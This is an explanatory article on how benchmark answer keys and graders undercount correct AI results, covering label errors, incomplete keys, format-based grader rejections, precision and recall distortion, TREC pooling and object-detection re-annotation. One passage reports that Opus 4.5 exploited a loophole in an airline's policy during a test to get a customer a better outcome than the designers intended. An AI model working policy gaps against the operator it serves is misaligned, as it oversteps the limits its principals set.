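# Scoring AI systems whose correct findings exceed the benchmark's reference answers

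## What answer keys are and how correct results fall outside them

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a set of problems and a rule for scoring attempts at them. The scores let people compare systems. Almost every benchmark relies on answers that people prepared beforehand, and the scoring rule counts how many of a system's answers match them. If the system is right and the prepared answer is wrong or incomplete, the two still don't match, so the scoring rule counts the system's answer as a mistake.

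This mattered little when systems made many real mistakes, but in some fields it now accounts for most of the apparent errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. The physicists traced 194 of them to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to the grading, and 19 to the model. Most of the 308 came from questions that a leading model had failed on every attempt. Such questions are more likely to be faulty, so the 19-in-308 rate of real model errors shouldn't be generalized to all apparent errors.

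### From a task to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer, and the metric is an exact match.

A math benchmark might include this problem: a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls; how many are left? The model's output is some written reasoning that ends with 18. The answer key, stored in the benchmark's files, is also 18. A program called the grader takes the last number in the output and compares it with the key, though a language model or a person can also do the grading. The score is the fraction of the benchmark's problems on which the model's answer matches the key.

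An answer key is the set of reference answers, labels or known findings that the grader compares the output against. Researchers often call it "ground truth" or the "gold standard", but those names overstate its authority, since a person wrote it.

Graders differ in how much variation they tolerate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, divides them into code, language models and people. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it is brittle and can reject a valid answer that departs from the expected pattern. Language models can grade free-form text, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human judges. Human experts are slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues found exact matching, a brittle code-based method, in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 40.7% used no other method. Only 17.1% used a language model as judge for any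 part of the scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings.

### Single answers and open lists

The answer key for a multiple-choice question or a calculation is complete once it contains the one right answer. Other tasks ask for a list, such as the bugs in a program, the errors in a paper, or the documents relevant to a search. Usually nobody knows how long the full list is, so the key contains only the findings people already know about. A system may well report something that matches none of them, which is an unlisted finding. An unlisted finding may be wrong, but if it is correct, it is also a surplus finding.

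Open lists need two measures. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, and recall is the share of all existing findings that the system reports. Suppose a file contains five real bugs and the key lists three of them. A system reports two bugs from the key, one real bug that the key lacks, and one false alarm. Three of its four reports are correct, so its precision is 75%. It found three of the five bugs, so its recall is 60%. A grader who has only the key would measure precision as two in four, or 50%, and recall as two in three, or 67%. Measured precision is too low because the grader counts the real bug outside the key as a false alarm, and measured recall is too high because the key omits two of the five bugs.

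Some builders avoid this problem by asking a narrower question. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses past bug reports to pair each pull request (a proposed code change) with one known defect. Its main measure is whether a reviewing system finds that defect, and even the strongest systems find only about a third. A separate "usefulness rate" measures the share of all comments that a programmer could act on. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) uses 100 errors that its author planted in research papers and counts how many a system catches. It ignores false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would score very well.

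### Four ways to be right and lose the point

A correct result can fail to earn credit for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. The key's entry may be false and need correcting. The key may be incomplete and need more answers added. The grader may reject the form of the answer and need to be loosened. Or the result may be better than the reference, in which case it has to be judged on its own merits.

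A false entry in an answer key is called a label error. If a quiz key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a system that answers Canberra loses the point. Experts make these errors too. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) rechecked 136 code defects that experts had compiled from 50 pull requests, and found that at least three entries were factually wrong or debatable. One listed a method with no implementation as a defect, but the programmer had left it that way on purpose.

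Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. In one physics problem that Ansari and colleagues repaired, the text did not specify a convention for the spin operators, and two possible readings gave energies that differed by a factor of four. A competent solver who picks a different reading from the one used in the answer key gets no credit.

An incomplete answer key can
 cause a grader to mark a correct finding as wrong. For example, the key to a proofreading test might list two spelling mistakes in a letter. A system reports both and adds, correctly, that the letter puts a Tuesday meeting on a Wednesday, an error nobody had noticed. The grader counts this as a false alarm. In the code-review list, each new pass over the same 50 pull requests found real issues that the previous pass had missed, and the list showed no sign of stabilizing. Zhang and colleagues also found 41 concerns that were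 missing from the list but had been raised by at least three independent families of tools. Agreement between tools is weak evidence, since they may share flaws from training, but manual inspection of the most common concerns confirmed many as genuine bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had flagged.

Scoring terms can hide the fact that a result outside the answer key may be correct. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) tests systems that copy data from agricultural studies into a table, and defines a "hallucination" as any value in a field that the key leaves empty. This definition also covers figures that appear in the study but that the human extractors skipped.

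A correct answer can also be marked wrong because its form differs from the key's. If the key has "March 4, 2025" and the system writes "4 March 2025", a grader that compares characters will reject it. In a more substantial case from the physics audit, a problem asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the key had (√6/18)P. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's expression. But the benchmark's grader, which measures how much editing would turn one expression into the other, gave the answer zero. Anthropic advises builders to write a reference solution for every task and confirm that the graders pass it. This catches tasks nobody could pass, but it doesn't show whether the graders would also pass a good solution in a different form.

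Finally, a result may be better than the reference. For example, a delivery-planning test might store a 40-kilometer route as its answer and give no credit to a system that finds a 35-kilometer one. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a test on handling a flight booking under an airline's rules because it found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had foreseen. The airline might side with the designers, since whether the outcome is better depends on whose interests count. Translation offers a clearer example. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks human reference translations alongside machine translations by the errors that annotators mark in each. It concludes that the human references are no longer the best translations and that automatic metrics don't detect this.

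### Who writes the keys

Benchmark builders get answer keys from whatever people or material are available. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of the benchmarks they examined included at least some items written by hand, while 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks, along with any mistakes in it. Exams and other existing material were used in 38.2%, and text generated by language models in 31.2%. Other keys come from crowd workers, who are paid a small amount per item to label images or sentences, or, in security tests, from the findings of professional auditors.

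Answer keys tend to be incomplete when they are made from material that people produced for another purpose. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues drawn from comments that human reviewers had left on 200 pull requests. Six language models then reviewed the same code, and 80 experienced engineers checked the output and added 1,114 issues. A key made from the human comments alone would have held about a quarter of the final list, which may itself lack issues that the reviewers, models and engineers all missed.

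Tests of AI note-taking use clinicians' notes as the answer key, and these notes have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations. By the paper's standard, every note differed materially from its transcript, with 7 to 11 discrepancies each.

Specialists paid to write an answer key in their own field also make mistakes. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to judge whether claims in AI-written research reports were supported. The researchers included hidden test claims whose status they already knew, mostly genuine sentences into which they had inserted an error. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which an AI system disputed existing labels and supplied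 evidence, and the specialists ruled on the disputes. Assessing evidence someone else has supplied seems to be much easier than judging a claim unaided.

### Why better systems run into the key more often

Part of the explanation is that the same false entries in a key account for a larger share of lost points as systems improve. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 40 false entries in its key, and no system's wrong answers match them. A system that answers 700 questions correctly will have about 28 of those answers marked wrong because of the key. It loses about 328 points in total, so the key causes fewer than one in ten of the losses. A system that answers 980 correctly loses about 59 points, and the key causes about 39 of those losses, or two thirds.

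*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in the task of choosing a word's dictionary sense in a sentence. Published systems scored around 79 to 83% for years, and researchers reasonably treated the labels as truth. Language models then caught up with those systems, and a model that disagreed with a false label was, in the paper's words, "penalized for being right." After three lexicographers reviewed the suspicious items, 211 labels were changed and 56 items were removed. The best models now score about 95% on the corrected test, and the top three model families are too close to separate statistically.

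Selecting for hard questions tends to raise the share of wrong answer keys, because builders often keep the questions that current models fail, and good models reliably fail questions with false keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark, have a wrong label, though part of that estimate relies on a single annotator. For the same reason, an audit of only the questions models fail can overstate the error rate of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined the 27.6% of that programming benchmark's problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

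With open lists, a stronger system looks in places that the people who wrote the key did not. Search-engine researchers met this problem long ago. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) recounts that the early Cranfield experiments used collections small enough for experts to judge every text. Modern collections are far too large for that, so organizers pool the top results of many search systems, have people judge the pool, and assume that everything outside it is irrelevant. A new system that retrieves good documents from outside the pool gets no credit for them. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) used 25 retrieval systems to look for such gaps. On average, relevant passages missing from the original key made up 17.1% of a system's top ten results, and the share was higher for several of the more advanced systems.

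### The case against crediting unlisted findings

Most unlisted findings may still be false, and a benchmark that credited them freely would reward whichever system reported the most. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that code-review agents designed to identify every hidden issue can bury useful comments in spurious ones. For CodeReviewBench, Zhang and colleagues showed experts 150 comments from review bots, and the experts judged only 60.7% of them to be about real issues.

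Results on the enlarged AACR-Bench list are worse. Given only the code change, GPT-5.2 found 47% of the listed issues, but only 7% of its comments matched anything on the list. Some of the other 93% may be correct findings missing from the list, but it is hard to believe that most are, because the engineers had checked output from GPT-5.2 and five other models when they built it.

How noisy a system's output looks also depends on what the system claimed to have found. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, a list of 45 supposed security vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by the project's long-time maintainer, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was backwards, and its proposed fix would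 have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The list's precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. The team had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which reduced the lower figure.

On some tasks, nearly all the apparent false positives turn out to be correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested language models as judges by trying to get other models to repeat a false claim, then checking whether the judges flagged the answers that did. Flags on answers that avoided the claim counted as false positives. Human review of 25 such cases found no genuine false positives. In 22 cases the judge had correctly caught a different error, in two the answer had the wrong label, and one was unclear. With only 25 cases, the true rate of genuine false positives could still be as high as about 12%.

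A figure from one of these tasks does not predict the figure for another, so someone has to examine the unlisted findings in each task, and benchmark builders often cannot. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), which presents a test of AI systems on the security of blockchain programs, says there is not yet a reliable way to tell whether an extra issue is a vulnerability the human auditors missed or a false positive.

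## How gaps and errors in a key change precision, recall and rankings

A system's measured precision depends on both the share of its reports that are true and the share of those true findings that the answer key contains. The second share is the key's coverage, written c. Because systems look in different places, the same key can have a different c for each. A key may contain all of a cautious system's true findings but less than half of a more thorough system's. The thorough system can then rank lower even if a larger share of its reports is true.

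### Precision

Suppose a system reports n findings, T of them are true, and M of the true ones are in the key. True precision is T/n, and c is M/T. The grader credits only the M matches, so measured precision is M/n. That fraction splits into two parts:

M/n = (M/T) × (T/n)

measured precision = c × true precision

The rule assumes that every entry in the key is correct and that the grader recognizes every match. Even a system whose findings were all correct would score only c.

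A low c does no harm to a precision ranking if it is equally low for every system, because all the scores shrink by the same factor. The order can go wrong only when c differs. If system B is truly more precise than system A, it still measures lower whenever

c for B / c for A < true precision of A / true precision of B

Take a program whose key lists 20 bugs. System A reports 10 bugs and system B reports 30.

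| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that match the key | 8 | 12 |
| True but unlisted reports | 0 | 15 |
| False reports | 2 | 3 |
| Coverage of the key, c | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| True precision | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Measured precision | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Measured recall | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Measured F1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

F1 is a common score that combines precision and recall. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A ranks first on both F1 and measured precision, even though B's reports are true more often and B found 27 real bugs to A's 8. The key lists only 12 of those 27, so B's measured precision is 0.44 × 0.90, or 0.40.

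B could not have beaten A on precision. A system that makes 30 reports can match a key of 20 entries at most 20 times, so its measured precision can't exceed 0.67 even if every report is true. The F1 ranking is easier to reverse. If the key had included just two of B's 15 unlisted bugs, A's F1 would have been 0.50 and B's 0.54.

### Recall

Measured recall can be too high or too low. If the 20 listed bugs and B's 15 unlisted ones are all the bugs in the program, A found 8 of 35. Its true recall is 0.23, below its measured recall of 0.40. B found 27 of 35, so its true recall is 0.77, above its measured recall of 0.60.

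The general rule compares c with the share of all existing bugs that the key lists, which is 20/35, or 0.57, in this program:

measured recall = true recall × (c / share of existing bugs in the key)

Measured recall is accurate only when the key contains the same share of the system's correct findings as it does of all real bugs. If the system tends to find the same bugs as the people who wrote the key, the key contains a larger share of its findings and measured recall is too high. If it tends to find other bugs, measured recall is too low.

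### Wrong entries

False entries in the key can also reverse a ranking, by rewarding systems that make the same mistakes. Let e be the share of entries that are wrong, a the system's accuracy on the sound items, and w the share of wrong entries that its answers reproduce. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × w

Suppose 6% of the entries in the answer key are wrong. System A is right 97% of the time and never reproduces a wrong entry, so it scores 0.94 × 0.97, or 91.2%. System B is right on 93% of the correctly keyed items and reproduces every wrong entry, so it scores 0.94 × 0.93 + 0.06, or 93.4%. System B's true accuracy is only 87.4%, because all its answers on the badly keyed items are wrong. It therefore ranks about two points above System A despite being almost ten points less accurate.

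With these figures, the weaker system moves ahead once it reproduces about 63% of the key's wrong entries. That could happen if it was trained on data labeled by the same people who wrote the key, or if it repeats a widespread misconception that they also hold. If its errors were unrelated to the key's, w would be small and the stronger system would normally still rank higher.

A perfect system would score 94% on this key. Any higher score is a warning sign, because a system can reach it only by matching some of the key's mistakes.

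### Correcting precision with a random sample

The cheapest repair is to check some of the unlisted findings. B has 18 of them. A reviewer draws 6 at random, examines each one, and finds that 5 are true. If the same proportion holds for all 18, then 15 are true. Adding the 12 matches gives 27 true findings in 30 reports, or 0.90. With M matches, U unlisted findings, and t true ones among s reviewed, the formula is

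corrected precision = (M + U × t/s) / n

The answer is exactly right here because the sample happened to have the same proportion of true findings as the full list. But six findings is a small sample. With five of the six true, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 17 true findings among the 18, so B's precision could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.97. That is enough to reject the measured value of 0.40, but not to show that B is more precise than A, whose precision is 0.80. If the reviewer checked 12 findings and 10 were true, the range for B would narrow to between 0.80 and 0.93.

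With only 18 findings, it makes sense to review them all. Sampling is useful when there are thousands. A random sample of 400 estimates the share of true findings to within about four or five percentage points, however long the list is.

The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks the most plausible-looking reports will overestimate precision. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't know which system made each report. The reviewer's mistakes directly affect the result, which matters in fields where claims are as hard to judge as they were for the unaided specialists in the *DeepFact* experiment.

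Reviewers can also maintain the key by adding the confirmed findings and scoring every system again. To be fair, they must then review the unlisted findings of all the systems. If they check only B's, they add only B's discoveries to the key, and A's measured recall falls because nobody checked A's unlisted findings.

### Estimating how many findings exist

A review of reported findings can't correct recall, because there may be bugs that no system or reviewer found. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count the fish in a lake, is a way to estimate how many. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

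Two searches for bugs can play the part of the two catches. If one search finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m bugs turn up in both, then m/n₂ estimates the share of all bugs that the first search found. Dividing n₁ by that share gives the total:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the example, the key's 20 bugs can serve as the first search and B's 27 true findings as the second. They share 12 bugs, so the estimated total is 20 × 27 / 12, or 45 bugs. Only 35 are known, which suggests that ten more are hidden. On this estimate, B's recall is 0.60 and A's is 0.18.

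The method works only if the two searches are independent, meaning that a bug found in one is no more likely than any other to turn up in the other. Repeating the calculation with A in place of B shows the error that can result when they aren't. All 8 of A's true findings are in the key, so the estimate is 20 × 8 / 8, or 20 bugs in total. That is too low, because the key already lists 20 bugs and B found 15 others. A may have found the most obvious bugs, which the people who compiled the key had also found.

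The error can be large. Suppose a program has 20 easy bugs and 80 hard ones, and each of two searches finds 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones. Each search finds 18 easy and 8 hard bugs, 26 in all. On average, they share 16.2 easy bugs and 0.8 hard ones, 17 in all. The estimate is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40 bugs, but the program has 100. The estimate is too low because the large overlap among easy bugs makes each search look far more thorough than it was.

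Estimating easy and hard bugs separately would fix this in principle, and with these averages it gives exactly 20 and 80. But nobody knows beforehand which bugs are hard, and the searches share too few hard bugs to give a useful estimate. The estimate for that group is 64 if they share one and undefined if they share none. When both searches favor the same easy bugs, it is safer to treat the combined estimate as a lower bound. Searches that specialize in different kinds of bugs overlap too little, so the estimated total is too high.

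### Pooled judgments at TREC

Search-engine researchers have tested how much harm gaps in a pooled key cause. Much of this work took place at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly workshop series that began in 1992.

The 1999 collection, TREC-8, has about 525,000 documents and 50 search topics. The organizers took the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 runs (a run is one system's ranked results for all the topics). Assessors judged the resulting 86,830 documents and marked 4,728 as relevant.

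*How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) tested whether such keys are fair to systems that arrive later. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) explains the procedure. Each run that helped to build the pool is scored twice, first with the full key and then with a key that omits the relevant documents only that run contributed. The drop shows roughly how much the system would have lost if it had arrived after the key was finished. Across all the runs, the average change was 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3. Replacing the assessors can change scores by as much, so researchers treated these differences as noise.

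Zobel also concluded that many relevant documents were probably still missing and that recall was overestimated. A key can have large gaps and still rank systems fairly if the gaps affect them all about equally. According to a TREC slide summarizing the study, the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics, which means c was below 1 but similar for all systems.

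A run that Buckley submitted to TREC in 2005 was a clear exception. It built its queries from the vocabulary of documents already known to be relevant to the same topics in an older collection, while most other systems gave high ranks to documents containing the words in the topic's title. Buckley's run put 2,750 documents into the pool, including 405 relevant ones that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. Without those 405 in the key, its score would have fallen by nearly a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202.

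Buckley and colleagues blame the size of the collection for the key's bias toward systems that searched by title words. The collection had about twice as many documents as the older one, and the pool took only the top 55 from each run. Documents with the title words filled most of those places, so assessors rarely saw relevant documents that used other words.

Zobel's test can miss this kind of bias. If all the runs in a pool work alike, they retrieve much the same documents, so deleting one run's unique contributions changes little. For a 2005 collection of 25 million web pages, the average change was a moderate 3.9%, even though each title word appeared in about nine in ten of the documents judged relevant. Searches that find the same easy items make the key look more complete than it is, as in capture-recapture. For the following year's collection, the organizers judged a shallow pool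 and then randomly sampled further documents. Soboroff (2007) reports that the systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool.

The older and smaller TREC-8 key has held up much better. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested it on a kind of system that did not exist in 1999. They pooled results from three neural search models, two conventional baselines and 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool. Assessors who didn't know which system had found each document then judged the 3,842 documents that nobody had judged before, and found only 158 of them relevant.

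The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was above 0.99 for both measures they tried, so fewer than one pair of runs in 200 changed order. No run had retrieved more than 23 of the new relevant documents, or about one for every two topics.

Rankings on single topics were less stable. On one topic with 28 known relevant documents, the assessors found four more, and one of the neural runs rose 53 places out of 134. The overall ranking on a benchmark with few items could easily shift this much.

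The neural models weren't a very demanding test, either, because all three were trained on a different collection and two scored below the simpler baseline. Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge that better-adapted models might have found more unjudged relevant documents, but doubt that the ranking would have suffered much. They credit the deep pool and several manual runs, in which people steered the searches. The manual runs alone contributed 1,131 of the relevant documents, and new pools built without them recovered fewer than 100.

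### Leaving unjudged results out of the score

A scoring rule can also ignore results that nobody has judged. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, introduced a measure called bpref that does this. It looks only at documents with a judgment and asks how often irrelevant ones rank above relevant ones. For a topic with R relevant documents in the key,

bpref = (1/R) × the sum, over those relevant documents, of (1 − b/R)

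where b is the number of judged irrelevant documents that rank above the relevant one, counting only the first R irrelevant documents in the list. A relevant document that the system doesn't retrieve adds nothing.

Suppose the key has two relevant documents for a topic, and a system returns five results. The first two are unjudged, the third is relevant, the fourth is irrelevant and the fifth is relevant. Average precision, a standard measure, takes the precision at the position of each relevant document and averages the values. It counts the unjudged documents as irrelevant, the worst case for the system, and gives the average of 1/3 and 2/5, or 0.37. Bpref ignores unjudged documents. The first relevant document scores 1 because no judged irrelevant document ranks above it, and the second scores 1 − 1/2 because one does, for an average of 0.75. The true average precision is 0.95 if both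 unjudged documents are relevant and 0.37 if both are irrelevant.

Buckley and Voorhees tested the idea by deleting judgments at random from three TREC keys and checking whether the systems kept their order. They counted two rankings as equivalent if tau was above 0.9. With a slightly modified bpref, the rankings stayed equivalent to the originals until only half the judgments were left in the noisiest collection and only a quarter in TREC-8. The other measures were generally less stable.

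Random deletion is a mild test because it affects every system alike. In a real pool, the missing judgments are for documents that the contributing systems didn't rank highly. Buckley and Voorhees warn that a good system with a new approach might retrieve more irrelevant documents from outside the pool than other systems do, and bpref would ignore them all. They wanted more evidence before trusting bpref with such systems. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, describe pooling as inherently biased against systems that did not contribute, and propose automatically building an unbiased set of judgments from the biased one.

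Ignoring unjudged results doesn't work for most bug lists. A TREC key contains tens of thousands of documents that assessors judged irrelevant, so a system can still lose points for returning those when the grader ignores the unjudged ones. A list of known bugs usually has no matching list of known false alarms. If a grader ignored B's 18 unlisted findings, only the 12 matches would be left, and B's precision would be a meaningless 1.00. To score on judged findings alone, the benchmark's builders would have to record the false reports that reviewers reject as well as the true ones they confirm.

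### One labeled answer per question

MS MARCO, a widely used collection for testing search systems, has thousands of questions but very few labels for each, unlike TREC-8. In its development set, 94% of the 6,980 questions have a single labeled passage. An assessor saw ten candidate passages from Bing and marked one that contained an answer, but was not told to find the best one. A system gets 1 point for ranking the labeled passage first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. If it ranks a better passage first and the labeled one second, it loses half a point.

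Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, checked how often a system's top passage might be better than the labeled one. They took a neural ranking system that had already dropped to 30th place on the leaderboard and showed crowd workers its top passage next to the labeled one. The two differed for 5,112 questions, and the workers preferred the system's passage in 58.6% of those cases. For a question about the steps of a waltz, the system's passage explained the basic box pattern, while the labeled passage gave only the leader's steps and referred to a missing diagram.

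The workers were far from perfect judges. Even when the system and the label agreed on the best passage, workers preferred the system's second choice about a third of the time. Random mistakes pull a preference toward 50%, so without them workers might have preferred the system's passages more often than the measured 58.6%. The experiment tested only which passage workers preferred, not whether it was correct.

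Arabzadeh and colleagues then made new labels for 500 questions. They pooled the top passages from leading systems with the originally labeled passage, had workers compare them in pairs, and took the winner as the new answer. A hypothetical system that always ranked the original passage first, for a perfect score of 1 under the old labels, scored 0.332 under the new ones. Twelve of the 16 real systems they examined scored higher. The system that scored best under the old labels came seventh under the new ones. Tau between the two rankings was 0.65, so about one in six pairs of systems switched order, mostly near the top.

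These new labels are also biased, because they come from the top choices of some of the systems under test. One system had gained a lot under the new labels, and it still gained when the researchers removed the passages it had contributed. To keep the labels up to date, they recommend that whenever a system ranks an unjudged passage first, assessors compare it with the best known answer and replace that answer if the new passage is better.

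Average scores on a leaderboard can keep rising even while systems lose points for ranking better, unlabeled passages above the labeled one. A new system may lose points this way and still score higher than older systems because it ranks the labeled passage higher than they did. When each question has only one label, this problem can't be detected from the key alone.

### Missing objects in images

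Object-detection benchmarks have the same problem with open lists. A detector has to draw a box around every car, person or other object of certain kinds, and a correct box around an object the annotators overlooked counts as a false alarm. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four well-known image sets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Crowd workers marked every possible object, with later workers adding what earlier ones had missed. Others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. Experts then examined 500 or 600 images from each set and counted the objects missing from the old and new keys.

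| Image set | Missing from old key | Missing from new key | Change in labeled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | +60.0% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | +8.6% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | +40.0% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | +5.1% |

The new keys are still incomplete, and for Pascal VOC almost one object in ten is missing. Wrong class labels are much rarer than missing objects. Experts estimated their rate at 1% to 4% in the old keys and found no significant improvement in the new ones.

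Some of the gaps were deliberate. KITTI, a set of street scenes for research on self-driving cars, has regions that its makers told users to ignore, and the experts counted the objects there as missing. Many of the other missing objects are tiny. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators had identified with high confidence, the missing boxes in KITTI fell from 57.4% of the original number to 2.4%. For COCO, which covers everyday scenes, they fell from 44.1% to 7.3%. The drop in COCO's missing rate in the table, from 13.1% to 6.1%, would explain only about 8% more objects. Much of the 40% increase therefore probably comes from a change in what counts as an object, such as labeling the members of a group one by one.

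The researchers describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable, and this is true for COCO and Pascal VOC. Grounding DINO, a detector that can look for any object a user names, came first on both sets under both the old and new keys. With the new key, most scores fell by a few points, and only detectors next to each other in the ranking changed places.

On KITTI, by contrast, RT-DETR-L was the best of the six detectors under the old key, with an average precision of 78.5 out of 100, and Grounding DINO was fourth with 29.2. Under the new key, Grounding DINO was first with 39.4, and RT-DETR-L fell to 27.3. The top detector also changed on Cityscapes, though by a much smaller margin.

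Penquitt and colleagues think Grounding DINO gained because the new annotations turned some detections previously counted as false alarms into correct ones. RT-DETR-L and the other detectors trained on KITTI's original labels seem to have overfitted to them. The old key suited those detectors much better than it suited Grounding DINO, so its gaps did not affect all detectors equally. Still, the two keys test somewhat different tasks, and a user who doesn't need to detect objects in KITTI's ignored regions may have good reason to prefer the old ranking.

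## Correct answers that automatic graders fail to recognise

The calculations above assume that the grader recognises every answer that agrees with the key. In practice, even when the key is complete and correct, graders sometimes reject a correct answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance).

Let a be a system's true accuracy, r the share of its correct answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Then

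measured accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × f

Suppose a grader rejects a fraction r of correct answers and accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. If r and f are the same for two systems, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − f. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors and gives rates for two graders on a set of competition math problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Two systems with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 80.6% and 71.7% with the program, but 78.8% and 73.8% with the language model, which is about half the true gap.

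A system's accuracy determines which error distorts its score more. If a system is right 95% of the time, the program's false rejections lower its score by about 10 points, while the language model's false acceptances raise it by less than 2. At the same error rates, a system that is right 30% of the time would lose 3 points to false rejections and gain 24 from false acceptances. A strict grader's mistakes therefore matter more as systems improve, as do false entries in an answer key.

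### Comparing text, numbers and formulas

The strictest graders compare characters. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a rule for competition math that treats several ways of typesetting one half as the same answer, but counts 1/2 and 0.5 as different. *TinyV* (2025) lists other correct answers that such rules reject, including "f(x)=2x" when the reference answer has spaces around the equals sign. According to Gupta and Joshi, the *TinyV* audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

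Many of these failures have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and tested them on four configurations of common math graders, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and adding a period to the end of an expression was enough to get it rejected. Because the rewrites were deliberate, these rates don't show how often the graders would reject a model's own correct answers.

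More elaborate graders run several checks in order. The one in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) first extracts the final answer from a marked box. It then removes units and formatting, and accepts the answer if it matches the key. If both are numbers, it accepts a difference of up to one millionth. If these checks fail, it subtracts one formula from the other and accepts the answer if the result simplifies to zero within five seconds.

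Each layer can go wrong. If the model doesn't box its answer, a grader could take the last number in the text, as in the baker example, but the researchers left out this fallback because that number may match the key by accident. Algebra software can time out on a correct formula, and it can't use context. A rule-based grader may not recognise that 3 hours equals 180 minutes.

Numeric tolerances are hard to set because the right one depends on the question. Anthropic mentions a grader that rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…. These differ by about 0.005%, so a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have accepted the answer. But one of the graders in *Where the Verifier Fails* had this tolerance, and it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. An error of one is harmless in many measurements but makes a count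 wrong.

The rejected 96.12 came from CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. CORE-Bench accepts any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall, calculated from three runs of each task. The usual formula puts the limits about five standard deviations from the average, so runs of 90, 92 and 94 would give a wide range of 82 to 102. If all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the range shrinks to a single point, so an agent fails for a difference in the last decimal places.

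*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team behind the test, reports that the team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand on eight tasks with faulty grading and accepted all of them. Some had failed because of tiny numerical differences, and others because the task allowed more than one interpretation. The team also removed a task whose dataset was no longer online, and the score rose from 78% to 95%. Anthropic describes a larger rise, from 42% to 95%, but the first 36 points came from running the model with different agent software. When the team built the test, the best agents scored about 20%, and the grading problems were much less apparent.

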